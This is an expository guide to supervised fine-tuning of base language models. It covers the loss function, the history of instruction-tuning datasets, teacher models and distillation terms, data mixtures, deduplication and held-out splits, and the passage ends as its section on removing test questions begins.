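# Supervised fine-tuning of base language models on instruction-response pairs, from dataset to release or rollback

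## What supervised fine-tuning does to a base model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a base model, a neural network trained only to predict how general text continues, into a model that answers instructions. Engineers train the base model further on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt or conversation with a response for the model to imitate. This training changes the network's weights, the numbers inside it, but not its design.

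The difference is easy to see when the prompt is a bare question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows outputs from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights, beside outputs from InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI made from it. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, about other characters. Given some Python code and a question about the purpose of a list in it, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options labelled A to D. Both are sensible continuations, since a page with one writing exercise often has several and questions about code often come from exams. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text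 on a random webpage".

These pairs are limited evidence of what SFT does, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to show the behaviour and InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning after SFT. GPT-3 also answered the code question about half the time. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Self-Instruct*. They gave GPT-3 only supervised fine-tuning, then tested it on 119 tasks that were not in the training data. Its score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The untuned model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and kept going past the point where an answer should end. The researchers set no stop signal, so the extra text probably explains part of the low score. A much smaller untuned model, with 11 billion weights, scored 25.7 on the same tasks, which is another reason not to treat 6.8 as a measure of what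 GPT-3 had learned.

### The training objective

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Training adjusts the weights that produce the probabilities. The software takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next tokens low probability. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. This is one gradient step, and the learning rate scales its size. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. At intervals the software saves all the weights to disk as a checkpoint,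 which is a complete model that engineers can test, train further or deploy.

SFT uses the same loss as the original training, as Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning* explains, but normally counts only the tokens of the response. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the response has three tokens: "Dodoma", a full stop, and the end-of-turn token, a special token that tells the software to stop. (A real vocabulary might split the name into several tokens.) With invented probabilities for the model before and after some training, the sum looks like this:

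| Response token | Probability before | −log p | Probability after | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Full stop | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| End-of-turn | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Sum | | 5.52 | | 1.02 |

The sum equals the negative logarithm of the product of the three probabilities, so lowering it means raising the probability of the whole response, here from 0.004 to 0.36. The end-of-turn token accounts for most of the initial loss and also has the largest gradient. A model gives each token a raw score before converting scores to probabilities, and the gradient on the correct token's score has magnitude $1 - p$, which is 0.98 for the end-of-turn token, 0.75 for the name and 0.20 for the full stop. One of the first things a base model learns is therefore when to end its response.

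The formula also has two limitations. First, during training the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, whereas in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Second, the loss treats the one given response as the only right one. "The capital is Dodoma" would be an equally good answer, but training on this example does not reward it.

### From FLAN to Tülu 3

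The first large instruction-tuning projects reused existing research datasets. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets, which covered tasks such as translation and sentiment classification. They fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion weights on the mixture and called the result FLAN. Before testing a type of task, they excluded all datasets of that type from training. With no worked examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on the same tasks without the instructions gave much worse results, so practice at the tasks alone did not explain the gain. In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, instruction tuning hurt performance on unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up the models' capacity. Later models of that size have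 become useful assistants through SFT, so the problem probably had more to do with the models and task collections of 2021 than with size.

Research datasets were a poor match for what people asked of a deployed model. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers requested, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used a demonstration set covering about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors. On customers' prompts, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data did slightly worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on these demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues put the compute for SFT of the largest model at 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3.

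Paying people to write examples was the main expense, and the next projects mostly replaced them with language models. Wang and colleagues started from 175 handwritten tasks and had GPT-3 generate some 52,000 more instructions, with inputs and answers. One of the researchers checked 200 of these examples and found only 54% valid in every part, yet training on the whole set produced the jump from 6.8 to 39.9. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used a stronger OpenAI model as the teacher, the model whose outputs serve as demonstrations. They obtained 52,000 demonstrations for under $500 and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA model for under $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89, though the judges were five students on the team. Alpaca also gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma.

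LIMA, a 2023 model from Meta and university researchers, was fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used 939,344 prompts for SFT in *Tülu 3* and released the data, the code and a checkpoint from each training stage, so outsiders could follow a modern recipe from start to finish.

### The place of SFT in 2026

SFT is now usually the first of several training stages after pretraining. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning as the typical components, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes that order in both Tülu 3 and the newer OLMo 3. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers,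 a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The order of training stages varies. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's eight-stage recipe, which begins with SFT, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with preference learning. SFT comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces occasionally, and those answers must be in a format that the scoring program can read.

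The Tülu 3 checkpoints give an idea of what a team gives up by stopping after SFT. For the 8-billion-weight model, the average over twelve benchmark scores was 60.6 after SFT, 64.7 after preference training and 65.1 at the end of training. Preference training made a much larger difference on AlpacaEval 2, a conversation test in which a judge model compares answers, where the win rate rose from 12.4% to 33.5%. The safety score fell over the same step, from 93.1 to 87.2. Alpaca and LIMA were trained with SFT alone, and a small, focused dataset can be enough for a narrow chat application.

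### Style or capability

Researchers disagree about how much such short training can teach a model. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggested that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the whole procedure, including reinforcement learning, used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in the original training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples would be enough for fine-tuning.

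LIMA is a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons, and overall they preferred LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In a separate test, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of a 7-billion-weight model's answers. Increasing the training data up to sixteenfold did not raise the grade, but filtering the data for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training data cut failures in conversation from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

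Instruction tuning helped FLAN on only three of seven tasks that were already written as sentences to finish, where an instruction adds little.

Human preference is a weak test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because someone choosing between two answers responds to tone and layout as well as correctness, and the hypothesis expects SFT to improve tone and layout. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used standardised benchmarks with objective answers and found that reasoning improved significantly as the number of examples grew. They also found that suitable training made models better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment directly,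 by giving a base model only that part and comparing it with the fully aligned model. The superficial part accounted for a large share of the gains, especially in safety and in reducing toxic output, but not all of them.

Chang and colleagues take the opposing position most firmly, calling SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model from the Chinese GLM family, on 9 million examples containing 27 billion response tokens. They then compared the result with the GLM developers' finished assistant, which was built on the same base model and had also been through reinforcement learning.

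| Benchmark | Amazon's model after SFT only | GLM-4.5-Air, finished |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 88.3 | 83.0 |
| IFBench (less familiar instructions) | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.2 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.2 | 73.9 |

These results are strong evidence that SFT can produce a capable model, but weaker evidence that it creates ability, because neither column shows the base model. The mathematics scores are also noisy. Each AIME has 30 problems, and repeated runs of the same Amazon checkpoint on the 2025 exam differed by 4.6 points, more than its lead on the 2026 exam. The largest gain by far is in following instructions, which a supporter of the LIMA view would have predicted. Chang and colleagues write elsewhere that SFT "elicits much of the model's capability", which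 is close to OpenAI's 2022 wording.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred and the fine-tuned model solves it in ninety, one researcher will say that SFT built the ability and another that it was already there. Giving the base model good example prompts and many attempts per problem would be a better test of this than comparing finished assistants. The two sides have also studied very different amounts of training, since Amazon's run used about 36,000 times as many tokens as LIMA's. The evidence so far suggests that a few thousand good examples can teach a capable base model the form of an assistant's answers, while reasoning keeps improving with far more data. A team should therefore decide which of the two it wants before deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

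### One training cycle

Suppose a team fine-tunes an 8-billion-weight base model on 60,000 prompt-response pairs, close to the size of the Alpaca dataset. If the average prompt has 150 tokens and the average response has 350, the dataset contains 30 million tokens, of which only the 21 million in the responses count in the loss. At 128 pairs per gradient step, one epoch takes 469 steps. Each checkpoint takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

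The team's work passes through these stages:

| Stage | What the team does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Gathers prompts and responses and sets the share of each source | Raw demonstrations with a record of their origin |
| Filtering | Removes bad examples, duplicates and questions from the tests | A clean, versioned dataset and a log of removals |
| Tokenising | Turns each conversation into tokens and marks those that count in the loss | Token sequences with their loss masks |
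| Packing | Places several examples in each fixed-length sequence | Training sequences |
| Training | Runs the gradient steps | Checkpoints and a record of the loss |
| Evaluating | Compares the new model, the candidate, with the incumbent now in use, including on harmful requests | Scores and sample answers |
| Releasing | Checks the scores against conditions fixed beforehand and gives the candidate to a growing share of users | A released model, or a rejected candidate |
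| Rolling back | Returns users to the incumbent if the candidate fails in use | A working service and a diagnosis of the fault |

The team has to keep each stage's output because a mistake can surface several stages after it happened. For example, if tokenisation leaves out the end-of-turn token, the dataset still reads well and the loss still falls. The fault appears only when the finished model answers a question correctly and then keeps writing. The quickest way to find the cause is to look at the stored token sequences.

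## Collecting demonstrations and setting the mixture

Before collecting demonstrations, a team writes a behaviour specification, a document that states how the finished model should respond in each kind of situation. Writers, teacher models and evaluators work from it, so a vague rule leads to inconsistent demonstrations. "Be helpful when a request is unclear" is too vague to define a good answer. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, gives a more usable rule for misspelled requests. The model should answer the intended question if it is recoverable, and ask if a guess could mislead. In one prompt, a user asks for a comparison of start-ups in Riyadh and "Duba", which could be a misspelling of Dubai or the Saudi city of Duba, so the model should ask which one the user means. If a user types "teh" for "the", the model can answer without asking.

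The team also lists the situations that the prompts must cover, usually in a grid, which makes gaps easy to see. For questions about the Arab world, the Jais developers crossed 22 countries with 29 topic categories, then varied the dialect, the difficulty, the kind of person asking and the form of the question. The grid should also include cases just outside each rule. The Jais developers took 1,761 prompts on religious and regional topics that an earlier model had answered badly and generated twelve variants of each. Some were hostile rephrasings that the model should refuse, and others were harmless questions on the same topic that it should answer. If trained only on the hostile variants, the model could learn to refuse the whole topic.

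### Sources of responses

Responses can come from five kinds of source, and most projects combine several.

| Source | Cost | Control | Typical defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | Highest per example | High, through instructions and review | Uneven effort and style |
| Teacher model | Low | Moderate, through the prompt | Confident errors, the teacher's name and habits |
| The model's own outputs, if a checker accepts them | Many attempts per usable answer | High where a program can check | Too many easy problems, right answers with bad reasoning |
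| Drafts revised until they pass an evaluator | Several model calls per example | High on whatever the evaluator looks at | The evaluator's blind spots, leftover review comments |
| Public datasets | Little to obtain, more to clean | Low | Mixed formats, unclear licences |

Recent open projects use less human labor than OpenAI did for InstructGPT. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues wrote responses by hand only for a set of fixed prompts. For Jais 3, native speakers wrote 1,392 seed prompts containing realistic misspellings, false premises and moral dilemmas. A model then generated five variants of each and answered them, and three judge models from different families removed 14.5% of the answers. A manual check of 100 of the remaining answers found 97 correct. This seems a good use of human time, because people know which mistakes real users make and a model can write the answers.

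Teacher models now write most responses in open datasets. Lambert and colleagues generally kept existing responses from people or leading models and used GPT-4o to replace those from weaker ones. A year later, in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to replace responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a team should expect to regenerate its data as teachers improve. The gains from imitation are also limited. Training their fine-tuned reasoning model further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a capable model, made it worse. Teachers can also pass on unwanted traits, which a later section covers.

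A team can instead have its own model attempt each prompt several times and keep the answers that pass a check, such as a comparison of the final number with a known solution. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 16 attempts, that is 97% for a problem with $p = 0.2$ but only 15% for one with $p = 0.01$. The dataset therefore has too few hard problems, which are the ones the model most needs training on.

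The same procedure works with a teacher model, which may solve more of the hard prompts. Ettinger and colleagues drew up to 16 responses to each programming prompt from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and kept those that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. However, a checker covers only what its author thought to check. The Jais developers wrote programs to verify 70 types of constraint on Arabic text, such as an exact count of a certain letter. Some responses met the constraint but ignored the request, so the developers added a judge model to catch them.

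Revision helps when a draft is mostly right. For error-prone topics in the country data, one model compared each Jais answer with seven passages retrieved from Wikipedia. If it found a mistake, another model rewrote the answer from the passages alone, and the first model audited the new version. Answers that were still unsupported stayed out of the training data. The final check also looked for audit comments that the rewriting model had left in the answer. *Motif 3* (2026) applies revision to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A preliminary SFT model identified the decisions where failed attempts tended to go wrong, and the developers generated similar situations with corrected continuations.

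Public datasets are the quickest way to start. Chang and colleagues took every SFT example for Amazon's Rufus-Air model from 17 public datasets. They regenerated no responses, but had to repair malformed reasoning tags and incomplete final turns. Public datasets often combine outputs from several teacher models, such as Qwen3-32B, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS in one of the 17.

### Providers' limits on training with outputs

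A team that uses a commercial model as a teacher has to read the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* explains that customers own the outputs of its Claude models but may not train competing models on them. Customers may use them to train sentiment classifiers and summarisation tools, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. OpenAI's *Education terms* also prohibit using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. These terms most clearly rule out training a general assistant, which is the usual product of SFT.

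Training one model on another's outputs is a form of distillation, and providers allow some of it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to enterprise customers. The public disputes concern much larger operations. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Chinese AI companies had distilled their models, which all three judged a breach of their terms. Anthropic counted over 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts.

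Practice has been looser than the terms. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by one of Olmo's developers, calls distilling from closed models a long-standing grey area and acknowledges that the Olmo models learned from both open and closed models. A team can mostly avoid this uncertainty by choosing a teacher with downloadable weights and a licence that allows distillation. With a public dataset, it should check which model generated the responses as well as the licence on the download page. It is less clear whether a provider's terms bind someone who only downloaded the data.

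### The record

The team can act on such restrictions later only if every example carries its history. Here is an invented record for the Tanzania question from the previous section:

| Field | Value | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| ID | geo-004217 | Finding the example in removal logs and fault reports |
| Messages | A user message asking for the capital of Tanzania and an assistant message answering "Dodoma." | Tokenising, and marking which tokens count in the loss |
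| Source | In-house geography prompts, batch 3 | Calculating the mixture, or removing a faulty source |
| Teacher | Example-Teacher 32B, release 2 | Finding all affected examples if the teacher proves to have a fault |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Deciding whether the team may train on the example and publish it |
| Date | 14 September 2026 | Finding answers that may be out of date |
| Version | Dataset 1.3 | Reproducing the data behind a checkpoint |

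Public sources come in many formats, so the team converts them to one. Chang and colleagues mapped every source to a list of messages, each with a role and a mark for whether it counts in the loss, and dropped records with no assistant response. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar list for an open model trained on AMD chips, but its developers removed all system messages, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. This simplifies the data, but the model gets no practice in following such instructions. For tool use, Ettinger and colleagues found that a single format was crucial to stable behaviour. The Jais developers stored the reasoning in their translation data separately from the final answer, so that they could easily train with or without it.

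### Counting examples and tokens

The mixture is the share of each source in training, and its shares depend heavily on the unit. Chang and colleagues broke down Rufus-Air's 9.01 million examples and 27.0 billion supervised tokens, the tokens that count in the loss, by category. The last column follows from their counts:

| Category | Share of examples | Share of supervised tokens | Supervised tokens per example |
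|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,080 |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,060 |
| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,740 |
| Mathematics | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,950 |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,360 |
| Coding agent | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,690 |

This looks like a dataset for general agents if we count examples, but mathematics is the largest category by supervised tokens. Mathematics and coding-agent data make up 49.1% of the supervised tokens but only 18.8% of the examples, because they contain long reasoning and long coding sessions.

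The token count is usually a better measure of what training emphasizes than the example count, because training software commonly averages the loss over all supervised tokens in a batch. An example with 7,000 supervised tokens then has about seven times the weight of one with 1,000. The measure is imperfect because tokens that the model already predicts well have small gradients, so a long, predictable solution has less influence than its length suggests. The example count is still useful for judging how many different situations the data covers.

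The same thing happens in a small dataset. Suppose the 60,000 illustrative pairs consist of 48,000 chat answers averaging 200 tokens and 12,000 mathematics solutions averaging 950. Mathematics is 20% of the pairs but 54% of the supervised tokens (11.4 million of 21 million). To reduce it to 20% of the tokens without changing the chat data, the team would have to cut the solutions to about 2,500.

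Published mixtures are hard to compare because developers count different things. The Jais 3 mixture contains 22.2 million examples and 40.8 billion tokens, but these tokens include the prompts:

| Jais 3 category | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|
| Arabic instructions, culture and safety | 25.1% |
| Data repeated from the starting model's earlier training | 25.0% |
| Questions about long documents | 17.3% |
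| English chat, code, mathematics and science | 14.5% |
| Agents and tool use | 14.2% |
| Translation and Arabic in Latin script | 3.9% |

The questions about long documents are under 1% of the examples. Most of their tokens are in the documents, which do not count toward the loss, so their share of supervised tokens must be far below 17.3%. Jais 3 also started from a model that had already been post-trained, and the repeated data was meant to protect that model's existing abilities. A team starting from a base model has no assistant behaviour to protect, so it needs a reason to copy that quarter.

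Ettinger and colleagues measured their mixtures by number of examples and built different ones for two kinds of model. Mathematics and science make up 42% of the 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering. They make up 17% of the 2.15 million examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and tool use makes up another 11%. These counts overstate the variety of the data. The largest mathematics source for Olmo 3 Think supplies about 753,000 examples, but each problem appears up to 16 times with different solutions, so there may be as few as 47,000 distinct problems.

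*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from the company Liquid AI, reports that mathematical reasoning makes up 7.4% of the data. Such a figure is hard to interpret without its unit, since mathematics makes up 12.7% of Rufus-Air's data in one unit and 29.4% in another. The LFM2 developers also had a dozen models attempt each question, used the success rates to estimate difficulty, and trained on easy questions before hard ones.

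### Tuning the mixture

The simplest rules give every source an equal share, weight sources by size, or set the shares by judgement. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) warns that with such rules a large source can dominate the mixture, and that small changes in composition can have large effects on the results. Teams therefore test one domain at a time. They fine-tune one copy of the model on a small base mixture and another on the base plus one domain, then compare the scores.

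For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues used a base mixture of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from each domain. They ran these tests on the older OLMo 2. A selection of the results:

| Training data | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (chat) | IFEval (checkable instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| + mathematics | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
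| + instruction following | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| + code | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| + safety | 28.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 |
| + real user chats | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |

Nearly every addition helped its own domain and hurt another. Instruction-following data improved the mathematics score more than mathematics data did, perhaps because it taught the model to put its answers in the expected form. Safety data lowered the average across the eight benchmarks, none of which measures safety, so a team that selected data by that average alone would have dropped it. In the parallel tests for Olmo 3 Think, almost every dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mixture included some of each.

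Adding a domain also adds training, so a fairer test would compare the result with a run that adds the same number of further examples from the base mixture. Removal tests start from the full mixture and leave out one domain to see whether it is still needed. If two mathematics sources overlap, though, removing either one changes little, and the team may wrongly drop both. Each test requires a training run, so it makes sense to try additions on a small base and save removals for a nearly finished mixture.

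A team can train several candidates on different mixtures and average the weights of the best ones, as LFM2's developers did for the largest version that handles images.

### Dataset properties that predict success

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues looked for properties that would let a team judge a dataset before training on it (*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, 2025). They fine-tuned 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion weights each, using ten public datasets, and tested them on 12 benchmarks.

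The best predictor was perplexity under the base model, and datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model. It is $\exp(L/T)$, where $L$ is the summed loss from the previous section's formula and $T$ is the number of tokens. The three-token answer about Tanzania had a perplexity of 6.3 before training and 1.4 after. Length correlated only modestly with success. Topic similarity between the training data and the benchmark was a weaker predictor than perplexity, although mathematics data did help with mathematics and code with coding.

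This is a correlation across ten datasets that also differ in many other ways. Minimising perplexity would be a mistake, because an answer the base model would have written anyway has very low perplexity, and the model learns nothing from it. The result is more useful for choosing between two teachers' answers to the same prompts. If both sets are correct, the one with lower perplexity under the base model is probably the better choice.

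Some other findings complicate the case for small, hand-picked datasets. With 1,000 examples from each source, Alpaca's machine-written data gave fairly consistent gains, LIMA's carefully chosen examples gave no substantial gains, and FLAN's data hurt performance on most tasks. Yet when Harada and colleagues tested three of the base models, they also found no consistent accuracy advantage for 20,000 examples over 1,000. That range is too narrow to support much of a conclusion about Rufus-Air's millions of examples, but the result is a good reason to run a pilot before paying for 60,000 responses.

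Whether two datasets complemented each other or conflicted also depended on the base model, though models from the same family behaved alike. This gives some support to Ettinger and colleagues' use of OLMo 2 for their tests. A team that switches to an unrelated base model should repeat its own tests.

### Gaps, contradictions and repeated phrasing

A missing kind of prompt is hard to find by reading the data, because every example present may be good. It shows up as a cluster of failures on one kind of request, even when the average score is good. The Instella-MoE developers automated the search for such clusters. They tested their model on a separate set of questions, used a judge model to describe what was missing from each wrong answer, and used another model to turn the descriptions into search queries over a large pool of examples. Training on 512,000 examples chosen mostly this way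 gave an average score 1.5 points higher than training on the same number chosen at random. The largest gain, 4.8 points, was on IFEval, although the search had targeted only mathematics and code. The method therefore seems to help, but not simply by filling the gaps it identified.

Contradictory answers have a predictable effect. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the demonstrations for one kind of request refuse and the rest comply. If the model refuses with probability $p$, its average loss on that choice is

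$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. A model trained on an even split will therefore tend to refuse half the time. The sign of this fault is an answer that changes between repeated runs of the same prompt, or between trivial rewordings. The remedy is to settle the rule in the specification and correct the examples, or to put whatever decides the answer into the prompt. Jais 3, for instance, has two modes, one with a reasoning trace and one without. Most of its datasets appear in both versions, and a tag at the start of the response tells the model which one to produce.

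Repetition is the easiest fault to measure. If most responses open with the same sentence, the fine-tuned model will open that way too, whatever the question. It can also overuse a format. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish cybersecurity model with only 42 million weights whose ordinary chat answers began to look like JSON, the structured format of its tool calls. Its developers then trained on conversation alone for the first epoch and added tool-use examples only in the third, at 15% of the data. They changed both the order and the amount, so either change could have fixed the problem.

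Some patterns are invisible in any single example. In multiple-choice questions that the Jais developers generated for an earlier training stage, the correct option was the longest in 38% to 57% of items, compared with about 25% expected by chance. A model trained on such data can learn to pick the longest option regardless of the question. Counting the most common openings, formats and answer positions takes a few minutes and is best done separately for each source, since a pattern that is common in one source can be hard to notice in the combined counts.

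## Filtering, deduplicating and removing test questions

Once the raw demonstrations share one format, the team validates them, removes duplicates, sets aside held-out data, removes test questions, scores the quality of what remains and selects the examples to train on. The cheaper steps come early so that the team doesn't pay for a judge model to grade broken records or duplicates. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) recommends removing duplicates before splitting the data, because otherwise copies of one example could land in both the training and the held-out data. The team must also remove test questions before selection, because a method that looks for examples similar to a benchmark will rank leaked copies of the benchmark's questions at the top.

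Some teams use a different order. In *LFM2 Technical Report*, people first read a sample of each candidate dataset and reject some datasets outright. Judge models then score the answers, and malformed records and duplicates are removed after that. The early human check makes sense because rejecting a dataset saves all the later work on it, but judging before deduplicating mostly adds computation.

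### Validating the format

Validation covers whatever a program can check without judging whether the answer is good. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues checked that every opening reasoning tag had a closing one, that the roles in a conversation followed each other in a legal order, and that the marks showing which tokens count toward the loss were consistent around tool calls. They also dropped examples longer than 120,000 tokens, counting the role markers and tool descriptions included in the training input because these can make an example much longer than its visible text. Length matters even in a small project, because if the software cuts an example at the limit and the prompt fills all the space, no response tokens remain to learn from.

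It helps to log which rule removed each record. If one rule removes a third of one source, the fault is more likely to be in the program that converted that source than in the data.

### Exact and near duplicates

An example that appears five times has five times the influence on training. *TuneAhead* (2026), which tries to predict fine-tuning results from dataset properties, links heavy duplication to memorisation and weaker generalisation.

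To find exact duplicates, software standardizes spacing and capitalization, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) and keeps one example per hash. Choosing which fields to hash is difficult. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing such data, hashes the instruction and response together, so it would keep sixteen different solutions to one mathematics problem, whereas hashing the prompt alone would leave one. Including too many fields can also remove distinct examples. *Jais 3* nearly lost a set of recorded web searches because the default hash covered the retrieved Wikipedia passages, which were so long that they outweighed the questions and answers. The hash marked 2,177 records as duplicates when only one was, so the developers switched to a hash of the question, reasoning, answer and tool calls.

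Near duplicates need a measure of overlap. A common one is the Jaccard similarity of two texts' word sequences, which divides the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences in either. Take the request "Write a short poem about the sea for my daughter". It has ten words and therefore eight three-word sequences, from "write a short" to "for my daughter". Three other requests compare with it as follows:

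| Other request | Shared sequences | Distinct sequences in either | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the sea for my son | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Write a short poem about the moon for my daughter | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Compose a few verses on the ocean for my little girl | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The first two requests each change one word, but changing a word in the middle affects three sequences, while changing the last word affects only one. The third request means almost the same as the original and scores zero. One word matters less in longer texts. In a text with 100 sequences, changing a word in the middle still leaves a similarity of 97/103, or 0.94. Thresholds of 0.85 to 0.9 are common, but they are not directly comparable across tools because CuratorKIT compares three-character sequences and TuneAhead compares sets of tokens.

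Comparing every pair in a dataset of 60,000 would take 1.8 billion comparisons. MinHash avoids this. It applies a hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest value. Each distinct sequence in the two texts is equally likely to produce the smallest value overall, so the two minimums agree with a probability equal to the Jaccard similarity $J$. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each text a signature of 128 numbers. The software then cuts the signatures into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole band, which happens with probability

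$$1-(1-J^{r})^{b}$$

With 16 bands of 8 numbers, a pair with similarity 0.85 has a 99% chance of being compared, and a pair with similarity 0.45 has a 3% chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further check for pretraining data, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one candidate into the other. The developers skipped this check for some very long documents, but an SFT dataset is usually small enough to run it on every candidate pair.

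Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can catch the "verses on the ocean" request. In the LFM2 pipeline, this semantic deduplication removed more data than any other step. It also carries more risk, because questions about the capitals of Tanzania and Tunisia have similar embeddings but different answers. Someone should read a few dozen pairs just above the similarity threshold before anything is deleted.

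### Splitting off held-out data

The team later uses the held-out examples to check whether the model has learned something beyond its training data, so that data must not contain close variants of them. Suppose the 60,000 illustrative pairs come from 5,000 seed prompts with 12 variants each. If the team holds out 600 pairs at random, an average of about 10.9 of the 11 other variants of each pair will be in the training set. The validation loss will then look good even if the model has only memorised the seeds. Holding out 50 whole groups of 12 also gives 600 pairs, but leaves none of their variants in the training set.

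A group should contain all the rewordings and translations of one prompt, all the solutions to one problem, and all the examples cut from one conversation. For instance, Chang and colleagues split long agent sessions after each completed response, so several examples begin with the same dialogue. A practical method is to hash the group's ID and hold out the groups whose hash falls in the lowest 1% of the range. The assignment stays the same as the dataset grows, so an example held out in version 1.3 cannot enter the training set in version 1.4.

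Splitting before quality scoring also helps because the held-out set keeps the kinds of prompt that a faulty filter would delete, and people can correct a few hundred answers by hand.

### Removing test questions from Rufus-Air's data

A benchmark score means little if the model was trained on the benchmark's questions. Decontamination means searching the training data for those questions. Chang and colleagues describe this process in unusual detail, and their account shows how much of the work is manual.

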